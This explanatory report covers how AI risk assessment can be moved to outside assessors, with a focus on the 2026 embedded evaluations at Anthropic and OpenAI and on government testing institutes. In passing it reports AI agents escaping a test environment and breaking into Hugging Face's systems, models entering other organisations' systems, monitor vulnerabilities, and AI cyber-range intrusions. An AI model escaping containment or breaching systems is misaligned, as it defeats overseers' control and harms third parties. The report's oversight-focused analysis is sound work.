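# Independent third-party risk assessment of AI: design options and evidence from finance, medicine and chemicals

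## What it means to move risk assessment outside the developer

Independent third-party risk assessment means that someone other than the maker of a product judges how dangerous it is. Outside accountants check company accounts, private bodies certify medical devices in Europe, and hired laboratories measure emissions from factory chimneys. AI developers, the companies that build models, have mostly assessed their own products. Legislators, researchers and some developers now want to hand part of this work to outside assessors. These could be government institutes, auditing firms, non-profits, or embedded evaluators who work inside the company with much the same access as its staff.

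The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (September 2026) describes current proposals that range from audits of particular uses to a government body that would approve models before release. It also warns that a badly designed assessment system could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

### What a risk assessment contains

Developers' safety policies typically have two stages, according to a report on third-party assessments by the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for AI developers. The developer first runs evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do, to check whether any capability crosses a threshold, such as giving substantial help with building a biological weapon. If one does, the developer adds safeguards, tests whether they work, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

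For example, in September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability under the company's own framework. OpenAI also tested the model's safeguards with jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into giving help it should refuse. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

The test alone cannot show whether 91.5% is good enough, because that depends on how many attackers try, how often they can try again, how useful the other 8.5% of answers are to them, and whether account monitoring stops them first. Safety standards treat risk as a combination of how severe a harm is and how likely it is, while capability tests measure only what a model can do. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found little guidance on how to estimate risk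 from capability test results. Anthropic attempted this in its February 2026 Risk Report, which considers its models' capabilities together with its safeguards and estimates the risk of several kinds of catastrophe. This step involves the most discretion, so it is where a company that wants to release a model can most easily judge the risk too favourably.

### Why developers do most of it

Some of the reasons for leaving risk assessment to developers are good. Developers know their systems best and control how they build them, so *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) gives them the primary responsibility for evaluating those systems. They also own the computers. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) list the drawbacks of letting outsiders in, including leaks of trade secrets,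 misuse of models without safeguards, and the staff time that supervision takes. They think safeguards from other industries can probably handle these problems.

The rules mostly permit self-assessment too. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) records it in 90 of 136 provisions. Thirty allow assessment by an independent third party, and some of those let the company choose between the two.

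Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue against leaving risk assessment to developers because developers cannot foresee every risk of their own systems and have a conflict of interest, since the company that decides whether a model is safe enough also wants to ship it. There is already some evidence that developers miss risks. British and American government testers found safety problems before release, which the developers then fixed. This shows that outside testing helps, but not how far self-assessments lean in the company's favour, which is much harder to measure.

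### Three steps that can move separately

Risk assessment involves designing the assessment (which harms to consider, which tests to run, what counts as a fail), collecting the evidence, and judging what the evidence means. A third party can do any of these tasks while the developer does the others.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that outside groups designed and ran their own tests of autonomy, deception and hacking on early versions of GPT-5. Test design and evidence gathering therefore moved outside the developer, but OpenAI still made the final decision about release, informed by the results.

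For gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI also produced the evidence itself. It retrained the model to test whether a malicious user could turn it into a dangerous biological or cyber tool, since few organisations outside the big laboratories have the equipment to do this. Outsiders reviewed the methods and results over several weeks. Their recommendations changed the final experiment, and OpenAI published which ones it adopted and why it declined the rest.

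Judgement alone can also move outside the developer. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report that rated the catastrophic risk from automated research and development as "very low". Anthropic had chosen the argument and gathered the evidence, and it gave METR additional non-public material. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support that rating, which Anthropic had not concluded itself. This finding is narrower than a claim that the risk is high.

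Outside bodies can also divide the steps among themselves. In a 2025 joint test of AI agents by government institutes, Kenyan researchers built tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, while Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no record of Kenya running a model. The paper also studied twelve African evaluation projects and found that control over the design brought at most partial independence when someone else controlled the computing, funding and model access. The sample is small, but the reason is clear, since whoever controls the computing can decline to run the test.

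### Confirming, retesting and replacing

How much an outside assessor adds also depends on what it does with the developer's work. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three functions, which it calls confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

Confirmation means checking the developer's own assessment. An assessor can rerun the tests, review whether they measure the right thing, or follow the whole argument from results to conclusion. Each method can miss problems that matter. If a developer tests for bioweapons risk with a quiz about pathogens, rerunning the quiz will reproduce the score but not reveal that the quiz measures ordinary microbiology. A review of the method could reveal that but would still miss a bug in the scoring code. A review of the full argument relies on documents that describe how safeguards should work, which may differ from how they work in practice.

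Robustness means testing the developer's claims by other methods. The assessor picks its own tests, or attacks the safeguards as a criminal would. This can uncover risks that nobody at the company thought to look for. It also costs more and needs deeper access, and its quality depends on the people doing it.

In supplementation, outside experts help improve the developer's assessment, but their job is not to scrutinise it. OpenAI, for example, asked biologists to try their own scenarios on a version of its model that refuses nothing, and to score how useful the answers would be to a novice. If a company lists such experts among its "external assessors", the public learns little about whether anyone checked the company's conclusions.

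None of the three amounts to replacement, in which an outsider designs the assessment, collects the evidence and makes the judgement that counts. The Frontier Model Forum states, as one might expect from an industry body, that outside assessments do not replace internal ones. Brundage and colleagues want far more outside scrutiny, but they also treat audits (checks of a company's claims or conduct against a stated standard) as an addition to internal safety work.

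### The choices every arrangement has to settle

Moving a step outside leaves most of the design open. Any arrangement, for AI models or for chimneys, has to settle six matters:

1. who selects the assessor
2. who pays it
3. what it can see
4. what it publishes
5. who can act on the result
6. who checks the assessor.

*Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) compared nine industries on choices like these. In AI, the developer has usually made most of them. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early audits in which the developer chose and paid the "external" assessor, set the scope, and in some cases could veto publication. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains the company's own rules for choosing outside reviewers and for their timing and access. A change to the policy in April 2026 gave some of this control to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of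 trustees that helps choose the company's board. The Trust can request a review and must approve the reviewers, though the company still proposes them.

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and never makes payment depend on the result. When the assessed company both chooses and pays the assessor, the arrangement follows the client-pays model used in company auditing.

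Charnock and colleagues divide an assessor's access into three parts: the model, information about it, and time. At the lowest of their three levels, an assessor can only send the model questions and read the answers, while at the highest it can examine the model's internal workings and retrain it. Time can be the tightest limit. Apollo Research, a non-profit, and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. An assessor with a few days and no access to the model's internals may well miss a dangerous capability, and its report will then give false reassurance.

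The contract excerpts that OpenAI released require assessors to get written approval before publishing research from the work, and they class the contract's terms as confidential. A redaction right is milder, since it lets the developer remove information from a report without blocking the rest. Evaluation reports have given readers little information about the terms assessors work under. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 reports by developers and outside groups on a scale from 0 to 2. The reports averaged 0.35 for describing the assessors' access and resources, and 0.15 for describing how the assessors were chosen and paid.

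After a risk assessment, someone has to act on its findings. METR could publish its disagreement with Anthropic, but it had no power to hold back a model. A regulator with licensing power could refuse a licence on the same evidence.

Assessors also need oversight. Accreditation is a formal finding, made before the work starts, that an assessor is competent and independent enough. In a back-check, someone else later repeats part of the work to see whether the first report was true. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, modelled on the body that oversees company auditors in the United States. Without such checks, outside assessors may drift towards the interests of the companies they assess, a problem known as capture that can also affect regulators.

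### Independence and capacity

Independence has financial, organisational and social aspects. An assessor is financially independent if its income does not depend on pleasing the company it assesses. It is organisationally independent if it can choose its methods, reach its conclusions and publish them without the company's permission. Social independence, which is harder to write into a contract, means that friends, former colleagues and hopes of a future job do not influence the assessor's judgement.

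Capacity means having the staff, skills, computing power, and access to the model and the documents needed to do the work. Brundage and colleagues estimated around the end of 2025 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessment of the most advanced models. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research 15 to 20, while the UK AI Security Institute had over 100 technical staff.

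Assessors with the necessary expertise often lack independence, because many of the people who know most about advanced models work for the developers, used to, or own shares in them. Excluding all of these people would leave a very small pool of assessors, but including them all would bring in their conflicts of interest. Brundage and colleagues suggest a compromise in which lead auditors hold no direct shares in the company and recent employees take on only narrow technical tasks. Auditors' fees can also compromise their independence. In other fields, rules often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees, but there are so few leading developers that a specialist AI auditor could hardly stay below that.

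An assessor's capacity depends partly on access, which is awkward because the developer grants it. An embedded evaluator sees a great deal but needs the company's cooperation every day, whereas an academic who tests a public chatbot has no obligation to the company but sees very little.

### A worked example of the client-pays incentive

Suppose an assessor has just found that a developer's model should fail, and expects five more years of work from that developer at $1 million a year. The five years is an invented figure, but the fee is realistic. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that an audit that takes several months and examines company information in depth would cost $1 million or more.

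Suppose keeping a client is worth $5 million to an assessor, and an adverse report halves the chance of keeping it. An honest adverse report then has an expected cost of $2.5 million. If the assessor passes the model anyway, there is a 5% chance that someone exposes the false pass, which would cost the assessor $10 million in penalties and lost business. The expected cost of the false pass is therefore $0.5 million, which is $2 million less than that of the honest report.

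An assessor's financial incentive to report honestly depends on its expected future fees (F), the share of those fees that an adverse report puts at risk (q), the chance that a dishonest report is exposed (p) and the cost to the assessor if it is (C). Honesty costs the assessor less than dishonesty when p × C is greater than q × F. Reformers can strengthen the incentive by raising p × C or lowering q × F.

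| Who assigns the assessor | Chance of exposure | Expected loss from an adverse report | Expected loss from a false pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 5% | $2.5 million | $0.5 million |
| Developer | 25% | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Developer | 40% | $2.5 million | $4 million |
| Developer, with only one year of fees left | 5% | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |
| Regulator or common fund | 5% | $0 | $0.5 million |
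| Regulator or common fund | 20% | $0 | $2 million |

If the developer still chooses its assessor, checks have to expose more than a quarter of false passes before the assessor earns more by reporting honestly. With only a 5% chance of exposure, the penalty for a false pass would have to exceed $50 million, and an assessor with 20 employees would go bankrupt long before paying that much. Limiting how long an assessor may serve one client helps by reducing the fees at stake.

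Assessors are more independent when the developer does not choose them. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes a pooled fund whose administrator selects, assigns and pays the assessors. An assessor would then lose no business by writing an adverse report, provided the administrator does not favour lenient assessors.

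Checks still matter under such a fund, because an honest assessor may do too little work. Suppose a thorough examination costs the assessor $600,000 more than a quick one that would miss the problem. With a 5% chance of exposure, the expected loss from skimping is only $500,000, so the assessor skimps. With a 20% chance, the expected loss is $2 million, so the thorough examination is worth the extra cost.

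These sums are crude because they count fees as pure profit. If the assessor keeps only 20 cents of each dollar, an adverse report costs it $0.5 million and the temptation disappears even in the first row. The sums also assume deliberate calculation, when much of the bias in such relationships may be unconscious, and they leave out the assessor's need for access. An assessor that accepts no money from developers still needs to see the next model before release, and Brundage and colleagues point out that this alone can put pressure on it to soften a report. Paying assessors from a common fund would not remove that pressure unless the developer also lost the power to decide who gets access.

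## Independent evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting independent evaluators work in their offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls this arrangement an embedded assessment.

Until then, outsiders had mostly tested models remotely. Remote tests can show whether a model knows how to make a weapon, but they show very little about what a company's own AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) can do on its computers, who watches them, or how much of its research they now perform. Some of the year's worst incidents began with models that only the developers were using. Anthropic, for example, disclosed three cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems during security tests.

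### From a three-week pilot to resident teams

In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. METR called one of them "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so a remote tester would probably have missed it. This is fairly good evidence for embedding evaluators inside companies. It is also a little alarming, since one person is unlikely to have found everything in three weeks.

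The next assessment followed an accident in July 2026, when models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Staff from METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, worked at OpenAI for six days to find out how the agents had behaved. Being there helped them because they could ask how OpenAI had put its data together, and they requested a fuller set of transcripts to make up for gaps in the first. But Charnock and colleagues list serious limits. The investigators could not question the model involved or inspect the infrastructure data directly, and there was so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

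In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised them "employee-like access" too. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. It also named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and said it was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. A week later, METR published the results of another three-week exercise, in which one of its employees and one from Redwood tested OpenAI's monitoring system and again found new vulnerabilities. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with the assessors Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

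### What each company agreed to

Anthropic has given six METR employees laptops, office space and internal tools that roughly match those its own risk assessors use. It encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories that the two sides agreed in advance. The Ukrainian news article *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) lists customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture as examples. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing what was removed. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and weaker rights to publish. The company compares the arrangement to resident examiners in large banks, though regulators,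 not the banks, send those examiners.

OpenAI made a separate and narrower agreement with each of its assessors.

Apollo Research has the longest pilot with published dates. According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026), six people will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that keep them aligned or under control. They will look at whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether it would be visible in the models' reasoning. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable.

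Another rule lets Apollo publish what it learns in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. For example, if an engineer told an Apollo evaluator that a safety monitor had been failing for weeks, and neither condition was met, readers could learn that information was missing but not that it concerned a failing monitor.

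Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks from early December reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour in its models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms. Its staff can study a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' unedited reasoning. They can ask OpenAI for more access, and Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce has editorial control, but it cannot publish any result about internal-only models. This is a large gap because the newest and most capable models are usually internal for a while before release. The full, unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

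METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. It can set its own priorities within that run. METR and OpenAI have reached only preliminary agreement on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will produce findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers to use in improving safety, though it will also publish some of what it learns. Goodfire's work is supplementation, one of the Frontier Model Forum's three functions. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks it looks a lot like contract work.

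OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. A delay gives the company time to fix a vulnerability before potential attackers can read about it, and is standard practice in computer security. But it could also keep an awkward finding from being published until after the model it concerns is released.

Several safety researchers told NPR that all this falls well short of Altman's promise. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Her point is that employees tell evaluators things the evaluators would not think to ask about. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive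 conversation.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads the programme, said the access covers some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. Both sides may be right, since assessors can have deep access on a few agreed subjects and still have far less access than an employee. Transluce wrote that its access "is not comparable to" employee-like access. Mowshowitz considers the four assessors good choices and is glad that OpenAI is doing this voluntarily, but thinks it plainly does not meet Altman's pledge.

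### Seven questions about the design

Charnock and colleagues break the design of an embedded assessment into seven questions. They ask for considerably more than either company has agreed to.

| Question | What Charnock and colleagues recommend | How the late 2026 arrangements compare |
|---|---|---|
| What should evaluators examine? | At least the monitoring of internal AI agents, the limits on what those agents can do, and model alignment | OpenAI's pilots cover alignment and monitoring. METR's remit at Anthropic is broader and includes incidents |
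| How should they gather information? | With the same access to systems, staff and documents as employees who do similar work, and with reasons for any refusal | METR at Anthropic comes close. OpenAI's assessors work from agreed lists |
| How long should it last? | Continuously | Anthropic has promised an ongoing arrangement. Transluce has six weeks and Apollo four months |
| When should it happen? | All the time, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes | OpenAI's pilots run on agreed dates |
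| What terms should govern it? | Access, security, independence and legal protection, all settled in advance | OpenAI decides on Transluce's further requests as they come |
| What should evaluators publish? | A detailed report at least every quarter, with narrow redactions | Apollo plans two reports. Transluce cannot report on internal-only models |
| Where should serious concerns go? | To a named senior employee, then to the board or another oversight body, and in time to government | Transluce can go to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee |

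The case for continuous assessment is that developers keep retraining their models, connecting them to new tools and giving them new permissions, so a review from March may be out of date by June. A resident team can also check whether a promised fix works. If something goes wrong, the team already has contracts and computer accounts in place, which might have helped in July.

Developers have reason to hesitate, because evaluators working in their offices will overhear some things that would be valuable to a competitor. Charnock and colleagues suggest requiring company-owned devices, logging and supervising evaluators' work, and imposing a waiting period before evaluators can join a rival. These measures seem reasonable for protecting files, but supervision could defeat part of the purpose of having evaluators on site, since employees are less likely to voice worries to an evaluator who is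 being supervised.

Legal risk is harder to remove. An evaluator who documents a failure creates a record that a court may later demand. Volunteering therefore exposes a company to a risk it could avoid by refusing, which could discourage the more careful developers. One remedy in the paper is an exit clause that would let a developer withdraw before the findings are published. This would reassure developers, but if companies withdraw when the findings are bad, the published reports will make the industry look safer than it is. Readers would at least need to know about every assessment that began.

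Charnock and colleagues also want the developer to respond publicly to each report by saying which recommendations it accepts, setting out a plan and reporting on progress. This would take little effort and give outsiders commitments to hold the company to, even when they cannot see the evidence.

### METR's two reports of November 2026

On 5 November METR published two reports with the most substantial results so far from work inside a developer. Both deal with automated AI research and development. If AI does more and more of the work of building better AI, progress could become too fast for safety work to keep up. Anthropic's policy has an early-warning threshold for this risk.

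METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much Anthropic's progress had already accelerated. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is about half a year of one person's work. The METR staff held roughly 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

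METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main measurement came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one number. Since October 2025 that number had grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that this last figure may be lower either because the index understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

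METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, but called this estimate substantially uncertain. Other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear right answers, so the estimate may not apply to messier work. News coverage tended to simplify these findings. AP (2026), for example, reported that Anthropic was developing its systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago", a broader claim than METR's.

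In the companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR checked what Anthropic had told the public in August. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. These findings are compatible because a warning threshold is meant to be reached before the danger arises.

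The disagreement was over an estimated speed-up close to a factor of two. In its public report, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two, and the company thought this more likely too high than too low but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

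Anthropic's sentence was defensible but conveyed less than the company knew, and no outsider could have noticed this without the private report. Revealing that gap is probably the clearest benefit of the evaluators' access so far. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further than her colleagues' review. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes her view that Anthropic had already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

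### What a reader can and cannot check

METR warned at the start of the acceleration report that, although it had been free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster.

A detailed account of how one company doubled its rate of progress would help every competitor, and could lead to the general speed-up that the assessors were worried about. That is a good reason to redact it, but a company would also want to hide it to protect ordinary commercial secrets. A reader cannot tell how much of the redaction serves each purpose.

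Readers can check parts of the report. METR lists the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are. They can look for mistakes in the reasoning from the published figures. They can also repeat part of the benchmark analysis with public models, but Mowshowitz points out that one could argue from those models alone that there was a single jump with no lasting change of pace. The scores of unreleased models make that hard to argue, and only Anthropic can produce those scores.

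Readers have to take the rest on trust. Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which is very important for judging whether the acceleration will continue. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to put it together, so another assessor might have read it differently. Readers also cannot know whether METR saw everything relevant, because it did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

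Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Repeatability is a particular weakness here because only a second assessor with the same access could check METR's work, and nobody has announced one.

Giving evaluators deeper access may lead to more redaction. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risk of AI agents escaping control. METR could state that, apart from exceptions it noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. It could not say the same in November. Two reports on different subjects do not establish a pattern, but one is plausible because the evidence that only insiders have is often what a company least wants to share.

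For both November reports, the contract let Anthropic redact any non-public information, a far broader right than the narrow categories it announced in October. The work had begun in August, before that announcement, so the newer terms may apply to later reports. A useful test of those terms will be whether METR's next assessment contains more of its evidence.

One remedy is to show the full report to someone who can act on it, as Transluce will do with OpenAI's board committee. Mowshowitz wants Congress to see METR's unredacted report, by subpoena if necessary. Either would help, although a board committee is part of the organisation being assessed.

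The report's value to everyone else depends on how far they trust METR, and its record gives them some reason to. In its May review of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) criticised the sample size and wording of a staff survey that Anthropic relied on, and noted the known difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions. In November it disagreed with Anthropic again. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, so it does not seem to have started with that conclusion. But METR has not yet had to call one of Anthropic's models too dangerous, and mild public disagreement is weaker evidence of how an assessor would behave with much more at stake.

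### How the arrangements measure up to the evaluators' own conditions

On 18 September, before either company had published its terms, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The letter's five conditions cover independence, a range of assessors, transparency, protection from retaliation, and access.

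To count as independent, an evaluator must not belong to an AI developer, do other significant business with it, or accept payment that depends on the findings. METR took no money from Anthropic for the November assessment, and Transluce is taking none from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace. This removes the future fees that tempt an assessor under the client-pays model. But METR says that AI companies have given it access and free tokens (credit for running their models), which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. However, METR reported in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it should be able to do without any one company's support.

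Goodfire is a harder case. OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned the offer down. The refusal is some evidence of Goodfire's independence, but assessing a possible buyer could still create a conflict of interest. Accenture would also fail the condition if it does other significant business with Anthropic, as large consulting firms often do with technology companies.

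The signatories also want several organisations with different expertise and viewpoints. OpenAI has four assessors and Anthropic at least three, but METR is the only one with employee-like access at Anthropic, and it is also one of the four at OpenAI. If its methods miss a risk, both companies' assessments may miss it too. METR's teams are also small, and each person it sends to one developer is unavailable for another.

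Different assessors may also depend on the same donors. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* examined 75 public system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model and its tests, and traced who carried out each evaluation and who funds those evaluators. Developers did 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves. The same few outside groups appeared in several developers' system cards, and in some cases a developer funded a group that helped evaluate it. The funding came from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and was more concentrated than chance would explain.

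These figures cover only what evaluators and funders disclose, and they count minor and major tests equally. Shared funding also does not show which way a bias would run. A foundation that gives money because it fears AI is unlikely to reward leniency. The more likely problem is that groups with the same backers all worry about the same risks and overlook others, so four assessors may provide fewer than four independent opinions.

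Social ties are harder to count, but the names on the documents about embedding suggest how small the field is. Jacob Steinhardt, who runs Transluce, signed the letter, and so did a member of METR's policy staff. Markus Anderljung and Stephen Casper, who also signed it, are co-authors of Charnock's paper. People who know each other this well can share knowledge quickly, but they may find it harder to write a damning report about a friend's employer. The overlap also means that evaluators helped write the standard for their own access, which is a reason for caution about its recommendations for more access. Waiting periods before an evaluator can take a job with a developer would reduce part of the problem, and OpenAI's protocols include them, along with disclosure of conflicts of interest.

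The letter allows companies to redact only for certain purposes, such as intellectual property, privacy, security and public safety. Anthropic's October terms seem close to this, but the redaction right it used in November was much broader. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce covers intellectual property "and other non-public information", and the ban on results about internal-only models goes further. Both companies do let assessors tell readers when redactions affect their conclusions. Transluce can also contact the board committee directly, which meets the letter's demand for access to oversight bodies.

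The letter calls for evaluators to have candid one-to-one conversations with relevant staff and to use the same systems as senior risk assessors. Access at Anthropic now looks close to what the letter asks for, at least on paper, but access at OpenAI does not.

Protection from retaliation is the weakest point at both companies. METR has independent funding, so it could survive losing a developer's goodwill, but it could not continue the assessment. OpenAI approves each person Transluce sends, though it may screen them only for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. OpenAI and Transluce have not yet settled the terms of the fuller assessment they plan for early 2027, so Transluce will write its first report while negotiating access for the next assessment. A company that shut out an assessor after a bad report would attract suspicion, which probably gives assessors some protection.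 That protection is weaker against less visible retaliation, such as approving fewer requests or letting a pilot end on schedule.

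## Government institutes that test AI models

Embedded evaluators work in a developer's offices by invitation. A government could give its own assessors a right of entry, pay them from taxes and make their findings binding. Britain and the United States both have public bodies that test AI models, but neither country has done all of this, and both bodies depend on developers agreeing to provide their models. The European Union has a legal right of access, but only recently became able to enforce it.

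### The British and American institutes

The British government set up what is now the AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023. Its job is to find out what the most capable models can do and what risks they pose before the public can use them. It has over 100 technical staff and a budget of roughly $80 million a year. It is a research organisation, so it cannot order a developer to supply a model, postpone a release or fix a fault.

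Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, consider the institute highly effective. They credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, and note that ten other countries have set up similar bodies. But they also point out that it relies on developers' goodwill. If a developer refused to cooperate, the institute could wait for the release and test the public version with its safeguards on, but that would show much less about what the model can do once somebody gets around them. The institute needs no permission to test models that anyone can download, but nobody can recall those models once they are released.

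The American body, part of the Commerce Department, began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In August 2024 it signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release.

The newer federal scheme for testing models' hacking abilities is also voluntary. The White House completed it in August 2026, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration had not released the text, so outsiders cannot tell what developers have agreed to submit, how early they must submit it, or what happens if a model does badly.

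CAISI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). If an in-depth audit costs $1 million or more, as Brundage and colleagues estimate, CAISI's budget would cover at most ten a year, with nothing left for other work. METR, a non-profit, raised commitments worth seven times CAISI's annual budget in six months.

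### One British assessment, from access to publication

In November 2026 OpenAI gave the institute a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. The institute tested it from 10 to 13 November, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were switched off, which a member of the public could not have arranged.

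The test used a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model tries to break into without human help. This one, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. Earlier ranges contained a weakness that the builders had planted for models to find. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the new range had no intentional way in.

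GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. In April, the institute had reported the first model to complete a range that simulated a small, weakly defended network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) calls the change since then a rapid advance.

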